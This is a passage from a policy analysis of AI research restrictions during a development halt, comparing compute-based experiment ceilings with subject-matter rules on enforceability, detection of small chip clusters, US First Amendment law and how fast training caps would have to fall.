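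Scher and colleagues argue that the effect on researchers is manageable because few of them are critical to frontier development. They estimate that leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical, compared with about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. But by these estimates the rule would be poorly targeted, since tens of thousands of academics would have to follow it mainly because of a few hundred company employees.

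American courts might not accept a rule that restricts publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an explanation of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech. A compute ceiling would probably be easier to defend because it doesn't forbid publication.

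### Exemptions and shared facilities

The usual argument that compute thresholds spare academics does not apply to a low ceiling. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes that argument about thresholds so high that crossing them costs millions of dollars. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $12,500 in chip time, which an ordinary research grant can cover. The article also recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, whereas under an experiment ceiling the threshold alone would determine whether research is restricted.

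If lawmakers exempted universities, a company could pay a professor to run the experiments it was forbidden to run itself. Companies already give some academics access to internal clusters with hundreds or tens of thousands of chips, as *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes, and the results are not always publishable. Even without such arrangements, university findings end up in frontier models, as the academic entries in Barnett's catalogue show.

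A narrower exemption could cover only teams that publish everything, as NAIRR already requires its users to make their results openly available. This would prevent abuse fairly well, because few companies would want to pay for large experiments that help their competitors equally. But publishing the results would also speed up progress for everyone, which defeats the ceiling's purpose unless the exempt work is limited to testing methods that are already public. Under that limit, Marin's forecast would qualify if it used a known recipe, and so would an attempt to replicate a published company result, but a first large test of a new optimizer would not.

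A shared facility could enforce such limits. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* proposes that governments fund computing for academics and prioritise work on interpretability, safety and security. NAIRR's existing procedure is a plausible model. Applicants send a proposal of about three pages with a detailed compute estimate, outside experts review it, and the programme answers within three months. At 45% of full speed, the 608-chip machine could complete a 10^23 FLOP run in a little over four days, or about 85 a year if it did nothing else. Reviewers would have to judge what each project was about, as under a content rule, but only for the few teams that asked to exceed the ceiling.

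The government has at least started to build the institution this would need. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent NAIRR operations centre (UC San Diego, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). But access to national machines is already uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. They also point out that people with heavy teaching loads have the least time to write applications. If a permit were the only legal way to run a large experiment, the universities with the most administrative staff would probably get most of the permits.

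Under a halt, universities would face inspections even if they never applied for a permit. A campus cluster of 300 A100s is equivalent to about 94 H100s, more than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. The cluster would therefore be monitored continuously even if none of its users ran an experiment above 10^20 FLOP.

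## Could a ceiling be enforced, and would it still need rules about content?

Inspectors at a monitored campus cluster could check compliance with an experiment ceiling largely by multiplying the speed of the chips by their running time. They would have to understand the research and judge where it might lead to apply a content rule. But the calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about, and an experiment on a small undeclared cluster could exceed a low ceiling within hours.

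### What an inspector has to establish

Suppose the hospital group tests its X-ray optimizer on a campus cluster equivalent to 94 H100s, under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP. The inspector has to establish how large each run was and whether it continued an earlier one, but not what the optimizer is for. At full speed the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 30 hours, so a week of steady power use could come from one illegal run or six legal ones. The inspector therefore needs job logs and the history of each checkpoint. Scher and colleagues list ways to confirm such records, including cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs.

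Officials could also make large runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Training a model takes much more communication between chips than running a finished one, so the MIRI draft lets its technical body impose such restrictions. If inspectors divided a 1,000-chip cluster into isolated groups of 16, a single run would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but sweeps of small runs could continue as before.

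Under a content rule, the inspector would have to judge how much the optimizer might improve general-purpose models, which power readings would not show. In a 2026 paper on verification, Scher says that software might learn to use these readings to tell training from ordinary use of a model, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, that AI systems screen code, experiment logs and documents, and that officials review results before publication. *Article IX* of the sister treaty would also place auditors inside projects that are difficult to distinguish from restricted research.

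Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A government that used automated screening would also have to prove to its rivals that the screening covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI system doing it.

Both rules also depend on people who report violations. Scher's model for this is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A technician can report that a run lasted three weeks on 100 chips without understanding it, whereas reporting banned research depends partly on the informant's judgement of what the research was. Informants may become scarcer. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would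 then still need chips, but hardly any staff who might report it.

### Which ceilings inspectors could check

About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less hardware than eight H100s. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters, although the paper doesn't analyse the question in depth. The draft agreement sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could find data centres of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because lower limits are even harder to enforce, but they also say that officials might have to reduce the limit to eight, the size Scher considers effectively undetectable.

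Koopmanschap and Barten say detection gets worse so quickly because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the facility has no distinctive outward sign. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

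Sales records are more useful for small clusters. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for 125,000 clusters of eight. But chips last only a few years, and governments can track new ones more easily because few companies make them. If production tracking worked, the hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out, and small clusters would become rarer the longer an agreement lasted.

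The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take for a single run, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 8 H100s | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.5 hours | 1.8 hours | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 10^22 | 15 days | 7 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^23 | 5 months | 10 weeks | 12 days | 28 hours |
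| 10^24 | 4 years | 2 years | 4 months | 12 days |

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is the easiest to check, because a 16-chip cluster would need two years to reach it. Inspectors would mainly have to find clusters of about a hundred chips or more, and it is uncertain whether they could. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP can be checked inside monitored facilities, which would hold nearly all of the large companies' chips. Elsewhere, governments would have to rely on what researchers declared, and a team with 16 H100s could use four times that much compute in a month and fifty times in a year. An undeclared cluster of eight chips could exceed a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP in an afternoon.

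A ceiling of around 10^19 FLOP would hide far more scale-dependent ideas than one of 10^22, but outside monitored facilities it would depend almost entirely on voluntary compliance. It could still bind the companies that train frontier models. Scher also points out that researchers who want to confirm an idea at scale need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. A hidden cluster of eight chips is large enough for many discoveries but too small to show whether they work in a frontier model.

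### Limiting scale and restricting subjects in American law

American courts treat limits on how people do something differently from restrictions on what they say. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret. It doesn't discuss experiment ceilings, but the distinctions it draws apply to them.

A law is content-based if it singles out particular topics or views. Courts presume such a law unconstitutional unless the government shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law regulates the time, place or manner of speech regardless of topic, and has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation to an important government interest. Mark and Scher contrast a state ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements, which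 is content-based, with a state ban on televised announcements after 10 p.m., which is content-neutral. A compute ceiling is more like the 10 p.m. ban because the same limit applies to chatbots and X-ray models, while Article VIII of the MIRI draft is more like the cannabis ban.

Classifying research would face an even higher bar, because it stops people from publishing. Courts call this a prior restraint and allow it only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of danger to meet that standard.

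Governments have restricted cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research by subject, and *Restricting dangerous research* reviews those cases for lessons about AI. In one of the main court cases on software, Daniel Bernstein challenged a 1990s licensing rule that covered his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the program expressed ideas to other researchers. Courts have been more willing to let governments regulate what software does, upholding a registration requirement for sellers of trading-advice programs and restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not the parameters of a trained model. A student's new optimizer is therefore probably protected speech, while a month of computation on a cluster is arguably closer to conduct.

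A ceiling still has some legal risk. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raises a First Amendment objection to a ban defined purely by scale, since the amendment also protects the right to receive information. No court has tested this argument. Mark and Scher warn that if the amendment protects AI development, an outright prohibition could come close to a prior restraint. A permit system is legally safer if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government must justify each refusal. The MIRI draft would need changes to meet these conditions, because it lets either country's inspectors withhold approval without a deadline or a fixed list of reasons. Exempting medicine or safety research would make the rule depend on subject matter again, which might expose it to strict scrutiny.

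### A training cap that has to keep falling

Even if everyone obeyed a ceiling, methods would keep improving, so governments would have to keep lowering the training cap that the ceiling is meant to protect. Suppose that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is just low enough to be safe on the day a halt begins. If the compute needed for a given capability then falls by a factor of r each year, the cap after n years has to be:

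10^24 / r^n

If r is 3, five years of progress require cutting the cap by a factor of 243, to about 4×10^21 FLOP. If r is 10, the cap has to fall to 10^19 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett's *The Closing Window* reports estimates of past progress ranging from 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
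|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3×10^23 | 1×10^23 | 4×10^22 | 4×10^21 |
| 10 times | 1×10^23 | 1×10^22 | 1×10^21 | 1×10^19 |
| 60 times | 2×10^22 | 3×10^20 | 5×10^18 | 1×10^15 |

The highest rate can hardly last, since after five years one H100 could do all the permitted training in less than two seconds. But one year at that rate would bring the cap close to the draft's free level of 10^22. This fits the view in *The Closing Window* that restraining progress for more than a few months would require some research restrictions.

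At the slowest rate in the table, the cap reaches 10^22 after a little over four years. Officials would then have to lower the free level too, which would make enforcement much harder. Sixteen H100s can perform 4×10^21 FLOP in three days and 10^19 in about ten minutes. If the limit on unmonitored hardware also had to fall threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. After five years it would be a fifteenth of an H100, roughly the power of a good gaming card. Scher and colleagues conclude that, if research continues at the usual pace, any verification system that isn't draconian would last only a few years.

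An effective experiment ceiling would gain time. If it halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, the cap would fall to about 6×10^22 after five years instead of 4×10^21, and would take more than eight years to reach 10^22. This estimate ignores longer reasoning, distillation and fine-tuning, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as other ways around a cap.

American agencies would struggle to lower a cap this fast. Mark and Scher say a major new rule needs a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of at least 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts about seven or eight months, not counting drafting. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about half at the threefold rate and about a quarter at the tenfold rate. Congress could exempt the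 agency from parts of this process. It could also write a schedule of automatic reductions into the law and let the agency adjust it as evidence came in.

### A list of known techniques above the ceiling

A ceiling might work better as the lowest tier of a combined system, like the one in the MIRI draft, which has a whitelist for larger runs. Scher proposes a related check, in which inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. If a team discovered a better optimizer in small runs, whether legal or secret, it couldn't use that optimizer in a large monitored run without the inspectors noticing. Scher considers this check one of the most valuable of the 28 mechanisms in the catalogue, because covert projects would want to use the large monitored clusters for their most demanding training.

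A list also makes the inspector's task easier, because checking whether a technique is on it takes some expertise but no forecast of what the technique might lead to. If governments froze the list on the day the halt began, nobody would have to decide which ideas are dangerous.

A frozen list would also block harmless changes, such as the QK-Clip rule that kept Kimi K2's training stable. To allow for this, the draft has officials approve a set of small modifications in advance and lets them add techniques to the list. Those officials would again be judging ideas, but only the ones somebody wanted to use in a large run, which are far fewer than all the ideas researchers try.

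A review of code would miss some important advances. For example, a run that followed the Chinchilla rule would have used entirely familiar code. A code review would also miss better training data. Inspectors under the draft would see the data, but Scher says that improvements in it could be difficult to detect or even define. Scher suggests, among other things, limiting the amount of AI-generated data, which inspectors could at least try to measure.

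The review also misses clusters that nobody monitors. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks. If published research had made training 16 times more efficient, that run would be equivalent to 1.6×10^24 FLOP with the old methods, which is above the draft's cap. The only protection against such a project is its small size. In a full year, 16 H100s perform about 5×10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest runs of late 2025. Methods would have to improve a thousandfold to close that gap. That would take three years at the tenfold rate and about six at the threefold rate, or about twelve and a half if a ceiling halved the threefold pace.

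### What would remain for a content rule

In a combined system, the ceiling pushes anyone who wants to confirm a scale-dependent idea towards clusters that inspectors have a chance of finding, and it lets most academics know in advance that they don't need permission. But it can't stop research that needs little compute and is dangerous in itself. The clearest example is research on training a model across many separate sites, which takes few FLOP to test. If it succeeded, a covert project could combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring, which would undermine the hardware limits that make a ceiling enforceable. *The Closing Window* classes advances of this kind as difficult to reverse. Research on chip design may involve no training runs. A government that wanted a ceiling to last would therefore probably need at least a narrow content rule for research that defeats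 verification. Barnett also expects that governments would probably have to combine compute caps with other approaches, such as legal frameworks.

Withholding a modest result has proved valuable before. Early in the Second World War, American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite the case as part of the history of scientific secrecy. No limit on the size of experiments would have covered the American measurement. But the physicists acted voluntarily, and their secrecy worked only because the German measurement was wrong.

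People who oppose any content rule can argue that if nobody can find eight H100s, nobody can find banned research on them either, so the rule would mostly burden people who obey the law. Scher replies that most people do obey the law, and that investors also avoid illegal work. Scher expects criminal penalties to cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, 10% would leave an improvement of about 12% a year, and the training cap would have to fall by a factor of only 1.7 over five years, compared with 16 under a ceiling that halves progress. Progress might fall less than effort, however, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas and AI agents could do some of the missing work.

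Opponents also object to what enforcement would involve. Officials would have to interview researchers, read their code and their conversations with AI systems, and perhaps give them lie-detector tests, which Scher lists as an option despite doubts about their reliability. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some researchers might move to countries that refuse to take part.

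Opponents would rather tighten the limits on hardware, cap each company's total research compute, or accept a shorter halt. At the threefold rate, governments could keep the training cap above 10^22 FLOP for about four years without restricting any subject, which is enough for a short pause but not for a halt lasting decades. At the tenfold rate, they would have only two years. After that, governments that still refused to restrict research would have to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. That would intrude on many more people than a content rule aimed at the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who can advance the frontier.
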